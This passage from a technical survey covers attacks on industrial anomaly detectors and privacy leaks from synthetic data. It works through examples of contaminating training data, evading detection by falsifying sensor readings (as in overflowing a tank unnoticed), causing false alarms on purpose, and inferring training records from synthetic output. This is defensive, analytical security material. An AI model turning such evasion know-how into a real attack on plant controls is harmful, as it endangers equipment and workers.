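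### Contaminated archives

Bad training data can also reach a detector without passing through an earlier version of it. An engineer who builds a new model from the historian may export a month of readings that includes an old fault or attack. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested this on 11 detectors with 44 SWaT signals and nearly 450,000 records. They contaminated the normal training data in three ways:

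- They added randomly chosen attack records, labelled as normal.
- They added the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- They added small random errors to some of the normal records.

The added or altered records equaled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. The data for setting the alarm threshold and for the final test stayed clean. The table gives each detector's F1 score after clean training and its lowest score across the 12 contaminated conditions. The lowest score is calculated from the worst drop that Ozbek and colleagues report.

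| Detector | Basis of the anomaly score | Clean F1 | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 consecutive readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How crowded a record's surroundings are, compared with its neighbours' | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detection | Angles between a record and its neighbours | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error of one record | 0.87 | 0.57 |
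| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around the training data | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Error after rebuilding a record from a few main patterns | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram score | How rare each value is on its own | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | Distance from the large clusters | 0.75 | 0.57 |
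| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate a record from the rest | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a centre computed without the most extreme records | 0.73 | 0.60 |

When Ozbek and colleagues added random attack records to the training data, F1 fell most for detectors that compare a record with its nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour method can accept an attack record once the training data contains five similar ones, and its F1 fell from 0.85 to about 0.34 with 1% attack records. PCA fits a few patterns to all of the data, so about 2,800 attack records among 277,000 normal ones changed it very little. The LSTM autoencoder had the highest F1 when trained on clean data, but fell to 0.44 with 1% attack records. The ordinary autoencoder's F1 declined gradually and was lowest at 10%.

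A detector can be stable under contamination and still miss many attacks. The isolation forest kept its score, but even after clean training it missed 42% of the attack records, compared with 31% for PCA and 20% for the LSTM autoencoder. On this dataset, operators who are sure of their training data would still do better with the LSTM autoencoder, while those with a poorly documented archive might reasonably choose PCA.

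The largest drops may be partly due to the experiment's design. For all detectors except the LSTM autoencoder, Ozbek and colleagues split individual records at random between training and testing. A contaminating record could therefore come from the same attack as a test record, only a second or two earlier. At the 10% level, the random additions used nearly three-quarters of the attack records set aside for training. The results show how well a detector recognizes an attack that is already in its training data. A jammed valve in the bottling plant's training data would probably do less to hide a different problem, such as a leaking pipe.

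The experiment was also more favourable to the detector than a plant would be, because it set the thresholds with clean, labelled data. A plant without labels might set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of the training errors, as the rover work does. If 1% of the training records come from an old attack and have the largest errors, the threshold falls within the range of those errors, and only the highest tenth would exceed it. The detector would then miss about nine in ten similar attack records, even if the contamination had not changed the autoencoder's weights.

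### Accident and intent

The contamination study covers a different danger from the two poisoning studies, although all three end with a detector that accepts attacks. Ozbek and colleagues describe ordinary ways for attack records to get into normal data, such as missing labels, careless merging of exported files and mismatched event times. For example, an engineer at the bottling plant might try to delete the three days on which the outlet valve was jammed, but use an alarm log whose clock is a day slow. The last day of the fault would then stay in the training set. An intruder with access to the historian could leave the same records there on purpose.

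An attacker can also choose which data to add, so the results from accidental contamination are a poor guide to the worst an attacker could do. PCA was among the steadiest detectors in the contamination tests, yet Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues in which carefully chosen data distorted PCA detectors in particular. In the same tests, adding attack records close to the average was often less harmful than adding random ones, at least at low levels of contamination. But this selection rule was crude and ignored how each detector works, so the result does not mean that random records are the worst case.

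Random errors in normal records did little damage in any of the tests. The errors had a standard deviation equal to 15% of the signal's, and they largely cancelled out because they went in both directions. Ozbek and colleagues say their result does not cover consistent errors, such as when a miscalibrated sensor adds the same error to every reading.

Screening an archive with an existing detector before training would remove many attack records included by accident, because they are often far from normal. It would not remove deliberate manipulation like the shift leader's, because those readings stay within the limit each time.

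### Defences and their costs

Lowering the alarm threshold limits how far an attacker can shift the detector at each retraining. With a threshold of 0.2, Kravchik and colleagues could hide a slow, false fall in a tank's level with one or two stretches of false data, whatever the length of the inputs. With a threshold of 0.1 and inputs of at least 10 readings, neither of their methods could hide it. They could lower the threshold to 0.05 without causing false alarms on SWaT. But SWaT was recorded over a few days at a small test plant, and a factory with changing recipes and seasons may have more false alarms than its operators can handle long before the threshold gets that low.

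In the same study, longer inputs lowered F1 only slightly, from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. They did not reliably stop poisoning, since six of the seven attacks still succeeded against the longest inputs. Kravchik and colleagues also ran two autoencoders side by side, one with inputs of 2 readings and the other with 22, and raised an alarm if either detected an anomaly. On artificial signals, an attacker needed 8 stretches of false data to hide the larger of two attacks from the short-input model alone, 5 to hide it from the long-input model alone and 62 to hide it from both. They did not repeat this test on SWaT or report how many false alarms the pair raised. Two detectors will normally produce more false alarms than one, unless the plant raises their thresholds and gives up some of the added protection.

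Another defence watches for the side effects of poisoning. As the pump detector's centre moves up, ordinary readings at the cool end begin to cause alarms. Kloft and Laskov propose that when the false-alarm rate passes a limit α, the detector should return to a safe earlier state and temporarily stop learning. They prove that the expected movement, in radii, then stays below

$$\frac{v+\alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}$$

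If one pump in ten sends malicious readings and α is 0.5%, the centre can move 0.23 °C, barely more than the 0.22 °C calculated earlier. The rule also prevents the runaway beyond the tipping point, because ordinary readings that fall outside the radius trigger the rule.

Kloft and Laskov's detector stops learning when its false alarm rate exceeds a set limit. In their web tests, small attacks did not trigger a limit of 0.5% needlessly. With one reading a minute from each of ten pumps, that limit would allow 72 false alarms a day before learning stopped, which is probably more than the operators could check. Somebody also has to decide which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting new data for a period such as 24 hours and estimating the false alarm rate before training on them. The detector then adapts a day late, and it does not adapt at all while learning is switched off.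 An attacker could also cause false alarms on purpose to keep it out of date.

In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, Bhargava (2019) looked for the drift that poisoning itself creates. The dissertation covers three detectors: the local outlier factor, the one-class support vector machine and the clustering algorithm DBSCAN. For each, Bhargava estimated the smallest number of false records an attacker would need and checked the estimate against standard test datasets. A plant could use this kind of estimate to learn whether an attack would take ten false readings or ten thousand. Bhargava could also detect the poisoning, but doing so made the detectors worse at their normal job. Telling poisoning from real drift is likely to be just as hard in a plant.

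Tests like these can only cover the attacks that researchers have thought of. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) instead calculates an upper limit on the damage that a large class of attacks could do to a given defence. Its figures are for supervised classifiers and do not carry over to anomaly detectors, but its results on removing outliers are relevant to both. For images of handwritten 1s and 7s, an ideal defence that knows what clean data look like was guaranteed to keep the error rate to at most 7%. When the defence had to identify outliers from the poisoned data, an attacker who supplied 30% poisoned data could distort the outlier removal and raise the error to 40%.

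The pump detector has the same weakness, because it measures each new reading from a centre that earlier hostile readings have already moved. If the plant also checked readings against a second centre, fixed at 60 °C using data from a month it trusts, the shift leader's motor would set off an alarm above 62 °C, however slowly it warmed up. But the fixed centre would not adjust to real changes, so a new pump that normally ran at 63 °C would set off alarms until an engineer checked it and approved a new centre.

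## Evasion and false alarms in anomaly detection

Evasion can keep a detector from raising an alarm even if the detector never changes, whereas poisoning requires one that learns from new data. An attacker can also cause so many false alarms that operators ignore the detector or switch it off.

### A low score and a real effect

To evade detection in a plant, an attacker must keep the anomaly score below the alarm threshold while still causing the intended physical effect.

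Suppose an intruder wants the bottling plant's mixing tank to overflow. The tank is at its set point of 0.60, and the intruder replaces the level reading with one that stays slightly lower, so the controller keeps the inlet valve open. Liquid flows in at 0.65 and out at 0.40, which raises the real level by 0.01 a minute, and the tank will overflow in 40 minutes.

Suppose the plant also has a flow meter at the inlet and a detector that compares the reported level with the level implied by the two flows. The detector raises an alarm when they differ by 0.10, which happens after about 10 minutes, when the real level is only 0.70. The intruder could avoid the alarm by stopping just before then, but the tank would not overflow. The change in level must match the difference between inflow and outflow, so one false value is inconsistent with the other two measurements. To hide the whole attack,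 the intruder would also have to falsify the inlet flow, and a different controller may handle that meter.

The effect of a false reading also depends on where it enters the system. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, distinguish two cases. A false value sent to the controller changes how the controller sets a valve. A false value sent only to the supervisory system does not affect the process, but it can hide another action, such as a command the attacker has sent to a pump. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, give the example of Stuxnet, malware that slowed nuclear centrifuges and falsified the readings they reported.

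### Access assumed and detection lost

Most of the detailed experiments on evasion date from 2019 to 2021 and use data from water systems. The table shows how far recall (the share of attacks caught) fell in two of these studies. WADI is a water-distribution testbed in Singapore.

| Study | Detector and data | What the attacker controlled | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erba and colleagues | Autoencoder, simulated water network | All 43 sensors | 0.60 | 0 |
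| Erba and colleagues | Autoencoder, simulated water network | Sensors of one controller | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Erba and colleagues | Autoencoder, WADI | 4 of 82 sensors, with full knowledge of the detector | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Erba and colleagues | Autoencoder, WADI | Sensors of one controller, without that knowledge | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Erba and Tippenhauer | Model of one sensor over time, SWaT | That sensor | 0.63 | 0.07 or less |
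| Erba and Tippenhauer | Rules learned from data, simulated water network | 4 of 43 sensors | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Erba and Tippenhauer | Classifier comparing three sensors over time, simulated SWaT | 1 of 3 sensors | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Erba and Tippenhauer | The same classifier | 2 of 3 sensors | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Erba and Tippenhauer | The same classifier | All 3 sensors | 1.00 | 0.00 |

An attacker who controls every sensor can evade detection by replaying old readings, which takes no skill in machine learning. Replay can make detection more likely if the attacker controls only some sensors. In the simulated network, replaying fewer than about 40 of the 43 sensors caused more alarms than not hiding the attack, because the old readings didn't match the current ones from the other sensors. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails when it covers less than 95% of the sensors. Their WADI results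 are less clear, because replaying a few well-chosen sensors also lowered the detector's recall there.

Erba and colleagues also tested evasion live on the WADI testbed. Without concealment, the detector caught four of five manipulations of the equipment. When the researchers also altered the reported readings, it caught none. They had access to all the sensors, so the test shows that evasion can work in real time on a running process, but not that an intruder with less access could do it.

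Knowledge of the detector mattered less than access to the sensors. On WADI, an attacker who controlled every sensor but knew nothing of the detector's internals reduced recall to 0.24 after recording only 16 hours of normal data. Erba and Tippenhauer fooled three of four published detectors with signals prepared in advance, some of which no real process would produce. They note that a person could have spotted these signals, so an operator who checks the trend charts can still add some protection.

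In another early experiment, Zizzo and colleagues attacked a neural network that monitored SWaT (*Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, 2019). According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), they could hide real attacks by compromising an average of 2.87 of the 12 monitored sensors.

Newer detectors can still be evaded. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites recent work in which optimised changes defeated current detectors for industrial data. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack on network monitoring that alters only the arrival times of data, so checking the values alone would not reveal it.

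### When most alarms are false

Lowering the alarm threshold makes it harder for an attacker to evade detection, but it also causes more false alarms. A detector that makes one decision a minute makes 1,440 a day. If 1% of its decisions on normal data are false alarms, operators get about 14 a day. Limiting false alarms to one a day requires a false alarm rate of 1/1,440, or about 0.07%.

Attacks are rare, so even a low rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Let *a* be the number of minutes under attack in a year, *N* the total number of minutes, *d* the share of attack minutes that the detector catches and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are true is

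$$\frac{da}{da+f(N-a)}$$

With 60 attack minutes a year and 90% detection, the results are:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,255 | 54 | 1% |
| 0.07% (one a day) | 365 | 54 | 13% |
| 0.01% (one a week) | 53 | 54 | 51% |

The table uses a detection rate of 90% throughout, although a stricter alarm rule usually misses more attacks. If the detector caught 50% of attack minutes at one false alarm a day, only 8% of its alarms would be true.

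These figures count each minute separately, which may make the detector look worse than it is. Sixty attack minutes could be a single incident, and operators would notice 54 alarms within an hour. The plant could also require three alarms in a row before alerting anyone. With a 1% false alarm rate, this would produce a false alert only about once every two years if false alarms were independent, but in practice they tend to cluster. Erba and colleagues ran their detector on the WADI testbed for seven hours without an attack and had two false alarms, each lasting 10 minutes.

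Frequent false alarms make it riskier for an attacker to avoid triggering any alarms. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes attacks that raise no alarms from "hidden" attacks, which raise alarms at the usual false-alarm rate. *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) explains that an attacker might use a hidden attack because an unusual silence could arouse suspicion. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a 1% rate, a whole day without one would be almost impossible. If they averaged one a day, 37% of days would have none even without an attack, so operators could learn very little from a quiet day.

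*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) reports a finding by Urbina and colleagues that tuning the threshold trades the number of false alarms against the greatest damage a hidden attack can do. For the tank, a threshold of 0.10 lets the real level reach 0.70 unnoticed, and a threshold of 0.20 lets it reach 0.80. An engineer can compare those levels with the height of the tank's rim, which is easier than estimating how many attacks will happen next year.

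### False alarms on purpose

Causing false alarms is usually easier than evading detection because the attacker only has to break a relation between sensors. In the simulated network, partial replays broke such a relation even though the attacker was trying to preserve it.

If each alarm at the bottling plant takes 15 minutes to check, 14 alarms a day take three and a half hours. An attacker who doubled the number of alarms would force the plant to respond. The plant might raise the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20, which would let a later attack on the tank deviate further from normal without triggering an alarm, or switch the detector off, in which case the attacker would no longer need to evade it.

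In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) assumed an insider who knew the detector completely and could alter all the data it monitored. On SWaT, the strongest alteration cut the detector's accuracy from 89.40% to 28.84%. Recall fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, but precision fell from 0.96 to 0.12, which implies that the detector flagged more than three-quarters of the records that counted as normal. The damage was therefore mostly false alarms, although the paper presents the attack mainly as evasion. The researchers relabelled the altered data before scoring it, so the before and after figures are not strictly comparable.

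Jia and colleagues expect false alarms to reduce confidence in a detector. Their experiments did not involve operators and so do not show how many false alarms would make them stop responding. The number probably depends on the plant and on whether any earlier alarms proved useful.

Before raising the threshold, operators should check whether the false alarms involve the same sensor or controller. If most of them involve the outlet flow, a technician can compare the flow meter with a second instrument, which would reveal a fault or forged readings. If the detector has to be off in the meantime, someone needs to monitor the tank another way.

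### Eleven detectors at three false alarms a day

Many studies report scores without limiting false alarms to a number that operators could handle. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, set that limit in advance. The detectors made a decision every 30 seconds, and the limit for the main results was a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day.

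The study compared 11 detectors from four families on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant with 53 channels of data, and on a real test loop for liquid sodium with 143 channels. Blakely inserted artificial disturbances at four levels of severity into recordings of normal operation and measured the share of affected readings that each detector flagged. The results below are for the second level, which represents an attacker who understands the process and keeps each channel within its permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would not go off.

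Each cell gives the result of the best detector in the family, first on the real loop and then on the simulator. The table omits a seventh disturbance, which replayed earlier readings, because the best score in every family was 0.00 on both processes.

| Disturbance | Classical statistics | Neural networks | Dependency models | Causal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 0.06 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.34 | 0.00 / 0.84 | 0.04 / 1.00 |
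| Small set-point changes that look like an operator's | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.12 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.65 / 1.00 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.02 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Linked channels moved together | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 0.41 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.09 / 0.83 |
| Sensors gradually losing precision | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.07 / 1.00 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 1.00 |

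The two neural networks, an autoencoder and a network that predicts the next readings, did much worse on the real loop than on the simulator. The four classical detectors, which include PCA and the isolation forest, did worse only on flow oscillation. However, the table shows only the best result from each family for each disturbance, and the classical family had more detectors to choose from. A plant that installed a single classical detector might not match every 1.00 in the classical column.

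Operators may still notice a disturbance when the value is low. An hour contains 120 readings, so a detector that scores every reading and flags 12% of them would raise about 14 alarms in that hour, far more than the usual three a day.

The detectors ranked somewhat similarly on the two processes, but about 22% of pairs swapped places at the 0.1% budget, and Blakely does not claim that the overall similarity is statistically significant. A simulator may therefore help an engineer shortlist detectors, but their detection rates have to be measured at the plant.

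The results are weak evidence that neural networks are worse in general. Blakely used one configuration for each detector, without tuning it to either process, and tested the detectors on a period included in their training data. Nearly all of the real loop's recording came from steady operation. Blakely expects that more flexible models could do better in a plant that often starts up, shuts down or changes product, such as a bottling line with several recipes. The two processes also differ in ways other than one being real and the other simulated, so the simulation may not explain the whole gap.

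None of the disturbances adapted to the detectors, so a capable attacker would probably do better than they did, including against the classical methods that scored 1.00.

### What benchmark scores show

Precision on public datasets depends on how much of the data comes from attacks. On WADI, the autoencoder that Erba and colleagues attacked had a precision of 0.77, a recall of 0.68 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, which implies that about 5% of the test records came from attacks. At a plant with 60 attack minutes a year and one decision a minute, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 0.008, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be true.

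The datasets also contain different kinds of attack. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis et al., 2026) divides SWaT, WADI and a third testbed dataset, HAI, into windows of 60 readings and measures five patterns in each: drift, spikes, oscillation, repetition and switching. In HAI, attack windows had larger jumps between consecutive readings than normal ones, with a median of 2.15 compared with 1.73. In SWaT, the jumps were much smaller during attacks, 0.03 compared with 0.22, because many signals barely changed. A detector that looks for sudden changes could therefore do well on HAI and badly on SWaT, and neither score may be a good guide to its performance at the bottling plant.

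Kampourakis and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on labelled windows. On SWaT, its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) was 85.44% when it only had to separate attacks from normal operation, but 37.84% when it also had to identify the main pattern of each attack. The score fell from 85.21% to 42.92% on WADI and from 76.67% to 58.01% on HAI.

Kampourakis and colleagues point out that the second task is harder and that its labels come from a rule of thumb, so the fall in scores does not prove that the first scores hid missed attacks. The scores do show that a classifier can detect an anomaly without being able to identify its type. Operators need to know the type because a slow drift may call for recalibration, while a sudden spike may call for an emergency stop.

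Benchmark scores are still useful for comparing detectors on the same data and for rejecting those that fail even on that data. They are weak evidence of how well a detector will work at a different plant. Ozbek and colleagues also warn against taking good results on clean data as evidence of robustness to attack.

### Defences against evasion

There is good evidence that physical consistency checks work against attackers who don't plan for them. SWaT has 23 rules that link sensors to equipment. One of them requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the tank level falls to 500 millimetres or below. In tests by Jia and colleagues, the rules caught 88.12% of the altered data that targeted only the neural network. But an attacker who could check whether data passed the rules, without being able to read the rules themselves, evaded them and still held the detector's accuracy to 39.56%.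 The protection also depended heavily on a few rules, with one accounting for 71.28% of the detections and seven never triggered.

A plant can also learn such relations from its own data. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) extracts linear combinations of SWaT and WADI readings that stay close to zero in normal operation and become much larger during anomalies. But it uses them to make attacks more believable, so an attacker with enough recorded data could learn them too. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* notes that nobody has measured how much a strict physical law narrows an attacker's options when the defender enforces it.

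If the inlet meter reads 0.01 too high, the level implied by the tank's flows rises by an extra 0.0004 a minute and the flow comparison raises a false alarm after about four hours. The plant could compare only the last 20 minutes to avoid this, but an intruder who filled the tank at just under half the earlier speed would then stay below the threshold and cause an overflow in a little over 80 minutes. A two-hour comparison also tolerates the meter's error and would force the intruder to take about eight hours.

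Independent sensors address the problem more directly because they limit what a single intruder can falsify. Erba and Tippenhauer illustrate this with a looped security video that shows sunshine while it is raining outside. Their most resistant detector compared readings from three simulated sensors with each other and over time. When they retrained it on single sensors, every attack they tried succeeded. Because the test was so small and simulated, it is better evidence for the principle than for any particular recall figure.

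Sensors are independent only if an intruder cannot reach them together. Two level sensors wired to the same controller help when an instrument breaks but do little against someone who has taken over the controller. For the bottling plant, a float switch near the top of the tank, connected to a separate alarm, would probably be a better purchase than a more elaborate autoencoder. It would also help when the level sensor fails.

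Combining detectors works if they measure different things. In Blakely's tests, one classical detector looked for rapid changes. It could not tell normal readings from readings shifted by a constant amount, and it ranked frozen sensors as less suspicious than healthy ones. PCA, which compares readings with their usual levels, separated frozen sensors from normal data perfectly. But a combination would not have caught the replayed readings, which every family of detectors missed at the 0.1% false-alarm budget. The detectors also have to share that budget, so to stay within one false alarm a day, two detectors that rarely raise false alarms together would each need a false-alarm rate of about 0.035%.

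Adversarial training has the weakest evidence of these defences. An autoencoder learns only from normal data, so someone has to generate altered examples for it, and a real attacker may alter the data in other ways. Jia and colleagues tried a related approach, training separate models to tell altered data from original data. On SWaT, a neural network trained on sensor changes of 10% did no better than guessing on changes of 1%. A random forest trained on the smallest changes was about 99% accurate on every type of change, so training on subtle examples may help. However, half of its test data had been altered. If it wrongly flagged 1% of normal readings at the bottling plant, it would add 14 false alarms a day.

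## Leaks and tampering in synthetic data

Synthetic records can contain traces of individual real records, because the generator that produces them is trained only on real records. Many people argue that artificial records protect privacy by design because they have no direct link to real ones, as Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) describe in *Synthetic Data*. The bottling plant sends its supplier synthetic records for a similar reason, since none of them describes a real minute on the line.

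### What a supplier could work out

Suppose the supplier also maintains machines for the plant's competitors. It has heard a rumour that the plant filled 160,000 bottles on one day in June for a secret customer, when a normal day is 90,000 to 110,000. The supplier can check the rumour by using membership inference to test whether a record of such a day was in the generator's training data.

Attribute inference guesses a missing value in a record. The supplier knows from its service log how long a filling machine ran on a certain day and wants to find out how many bottles the plant rejected. It trains a model on the synthetic records to predict rejects from running hours, then applies the model to that day. A correct guess doesn't prove that the record leaked, because running hours may predict rejects in any bottling plant. Stadler and colleagues therefore measure how much more often the guess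 is right when the record was in the generator's training data than when it was not.

Model extraction means copying a model by studying its outputs. *LOGAN* (2017), an early study of membership inference on generative models, trains a GAN on the target model's output and uses this local copy to attack the original. The supplier could train its own generator on the plant's synthetic records in the same way and use it to produce unlimited further records, though any errors in the plant's generator would probably carry over.

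### Overfitting and rare records

A generator leaks most when it overfits, which means that it memorizes training records instead of learning the general pattern. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019) use this in *GAN-Leaks*, where the attacker checks how close a suspected record is to the nearest generated one. A refined version also takes into account how common such records are. In the form used by Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026) in *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, the comparison is

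$$c(x)=\min_{g}\lvert x-g\rvert-\min_{r}\lvert x-r\rvert$$

where *x* is the suspected record, *g* runs over the synthetic records and *r* over real reference records that were not used for training. A strongly negative result suggests that *x* was in the training data.

Suppose the plant's synthetic records include a day with 158,000 bottles, and the busiest day at a similar plant was 125,000. For the rumoured day of 160,000 bottles, *c* is 2,000 − 35,000, or −33,000. For an ordinary day of 100,000 bottles, both distances might be about 100, so *c* is close to zero. Hundreds of real days could have led the generator to produce a day near 100,000, but only one could have led it to produce a day of 158,000.

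### Early experiments

Stadler and colleagues tested this difference between ordinary and rare records. They trained generators on sets of 1,000 records that either included or left out a chosen target. An attacker who saw only 1,000 synthetic records then had to guess whether the target had been in the training data. To prepare, the attacker trained similar generators, called shadow models, on reference data with and without the target and learned how their outputs differed.

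The protection score is 1 minus the difference between the attacker's true-positive and false-positive rates. A score of 1 means the attacker learned nothing, and 0 means the synthetic data gave no more protection than if the plant had shared the real data. Randomly chosen records scored close to 1. But in data on Texas hospital patients, four of five outliers scored below 0.8 with all three unprotected generators, and one scored below 0.005 with CTGAN, a GAN for tables.

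A firm could not have predicted which outliers would be exposed, because that depended on the generator and on the statistics the attacker examined. Even a very simple generator that sampled each column independently left some records exposed.

In early work on images, leakage also depended on the type of generator. *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (2019) reports that GANs leaked less than variational autoencoders. It also argues for testing whole sets of records, so that a regulator could check whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. A supplier with a week of service logs could test the same way whether the plant's training data included that week.

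### Tabular and time-series generators since 2025

Much of the recent work concerns diffusion models, which generate a record by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition in which 71 participants attacked diffusion models trained on samples of 20,000 bank transactions. An attack's score was the share of training records it identified while wrongly flagging at most 10% of other records, so random guessing would score 10%.

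For single tables, the best attack found 46% of the training records when it had access to the model, and 25% when it had only synthetic data, as the bottling plant's supplier does. Half of the records in the competition came from the training data, so at the 25% rate, about 71% of the flagged records had been in the training data. This is far from proof about any one record, but it is more than a plant would expect to reveal by sharing synthetic data.

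*Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025) reports that existing attacks designed for images were ineffective on tables, so the winning team first had to adapt one. It also reports that success depended heavily on the choice of starting noise. A generator that withstands one attack may therefore fail against a better one.

In *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models*, Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues (2026) used the leading attacks from the competition to find out what makes these generators leak. Leakage rose with longer training, larger models and the release of more synthetic records, and fell sharply with more training data. For one generator trained on a small dataset, releasing ten times as many synthetic records as there were training records increased the risk drastically. The plant can therefore reduce its risk by sending the supplier no more synthetic records than it needs.

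The attackers did not need much computing power or precise knowledge. For the version of the winning attack with access to the target model, training only one shadow model reduced success by less than three percentage points. The version that used only synthetic output remained nearly as effective when random values replaced half of the columns in the attacker's reference data.

Zamanlooy and colleagues also examined a common privacy check, distance to closest record. Their version counts the synthetic records that are closer to a training record than to a real record kept out of training. For one of the two generators, TabDiff, this figure stayed near its ideal value even as the attacks became much more successful. If the plant relied on this check, it could approve a dataset that leaks.

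Zhumagambetov and colleagues found a more reassuring result for time series. They tested four generators, including a GAN and a diffusion model, on intensive-care data with nine measurements at 288 time points. Once a generator had trained on more than 500 patient sequences, none of the attacks did better than chance. The diffusion model was the most vulnerable of the four when trained on very few sequences.

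The bottling plant should be careful about relying on that threshold. If each of its sequences covers one day, a year provides only 365. The study also excluded attackers with access to the model and averaged over all patients, which can hide a few exposed outliers. Two of its attacks were so weak that they failed on sets of more than 250 sequences even when the researchers gave them the real training data instead of synthetic data.

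Models that fill gaps in sensor records can also leak information about their training data. *A new membership inference attack that spots memorization* (2025) shows this for two such models, one based on an autoencoder. A plant that fills in missing readings this way before sharing its data may therefore reveal other readings.

### Differential privacy

The formal definition of differential privacy compares two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one record. A training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

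$$P(A(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(A(D')\in S)+\delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ allows a small probability of exceeding the limit. The guarantee also covers synthetic records drawn from the trained model, because they are calculated from its output.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Suppose *D* contains the record of the 160,000-bottle day and *D′* has another day in its place. Let *S* be all the outputs that would lead the supplier to say "this day was in the data". The probability of landing in *S* is the true-positive rate (TPR) when the generator trained on *D*, and the false-positive rate (FPR) when it trained on *D′*. Putting these into the definition gives

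$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta$$

With δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of 1%, an ε of 1 allows a true-positive rate of at most 2.7%. With an ε of 8, the formula gives 2,981%, which is no limit at all. Applying the definition to the opposite answer, "this day was not in the data", gives a second limit:

$$\text{TPR}\le 1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\text{FPR}-\delta)$$

For ε = 8, this lowers the maximum only to 99.97%. The table shows the lower of the two limits for δ = 0.

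| ε | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | At 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 27.2% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 73.9% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.4% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

In the MIDST competition, the best attack using only synthetic data found 25% of the training records at a 10% false positive rate. The generators it attacked did not use differential privacy. A guarantee with an ε of 1 would allow a slightly higher detection rate at the same false positive rate. But the guarantee applies to every record, including outliers, while the competition result is an average that can obscure them. With a large ε, the guarantee does not rule out a successful attack, though an attack may still fail.

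A plant also has to decide what counts as one record. If each minute is a record, an ε of 1 protects single minutes, but the secret order took a whole day. When δ is 0, the guarantee for a group of *k* records weakens to *k*ε, so the ε for a day of 1,440 minutes is 1,440. To protect the order, the plant would have to treat each day as one record, which leaves far fewer records to train on.

Software errors can also break the guarantee. Stadler and colleagues tested two generators that were supposed to have an ε of 0.1, which should have kept the protection score above 0.89, but two of five outliers scored below 0.1. The programs had read the range of each column from the private data, so a single extreme value changed the range of the synthetic records. A plant can avoid this mistake by taking the ranges from its sensors' data sheets.

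The same ε may not give the same practical protection in every type of model. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) concludes that diffusion models are more vulnerable to membership inference than GANs with the same privacy budget. The limits in the table still apply to both, but attacks may come closer to them on diffusion models.

### The cost in data quality

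Stadler and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness by training classifiers to sort patients into five classes by risk of death. They compared real data, data cleaned by conventional rules such as removing rare categories, and synthetic data from a Bayesian network, which models how the columns depend on one another.

| Training data | Accuracy with 1,000 records | Accuracy with 5,000 records |
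|---|---|---|
| Real | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Synthetic, no formal protection | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 62.0% | 68.4% |

Conventional cleaning reached 70.5% with 1,000 records, better than either synthetic set, but left some outliers exposed. With 5,000 records, the protected generator performed almost as well as the unprotected one, so a plant with a long archive would probably lose less accuracy. However, an ε of 10 offers almost no privacy guarantee.

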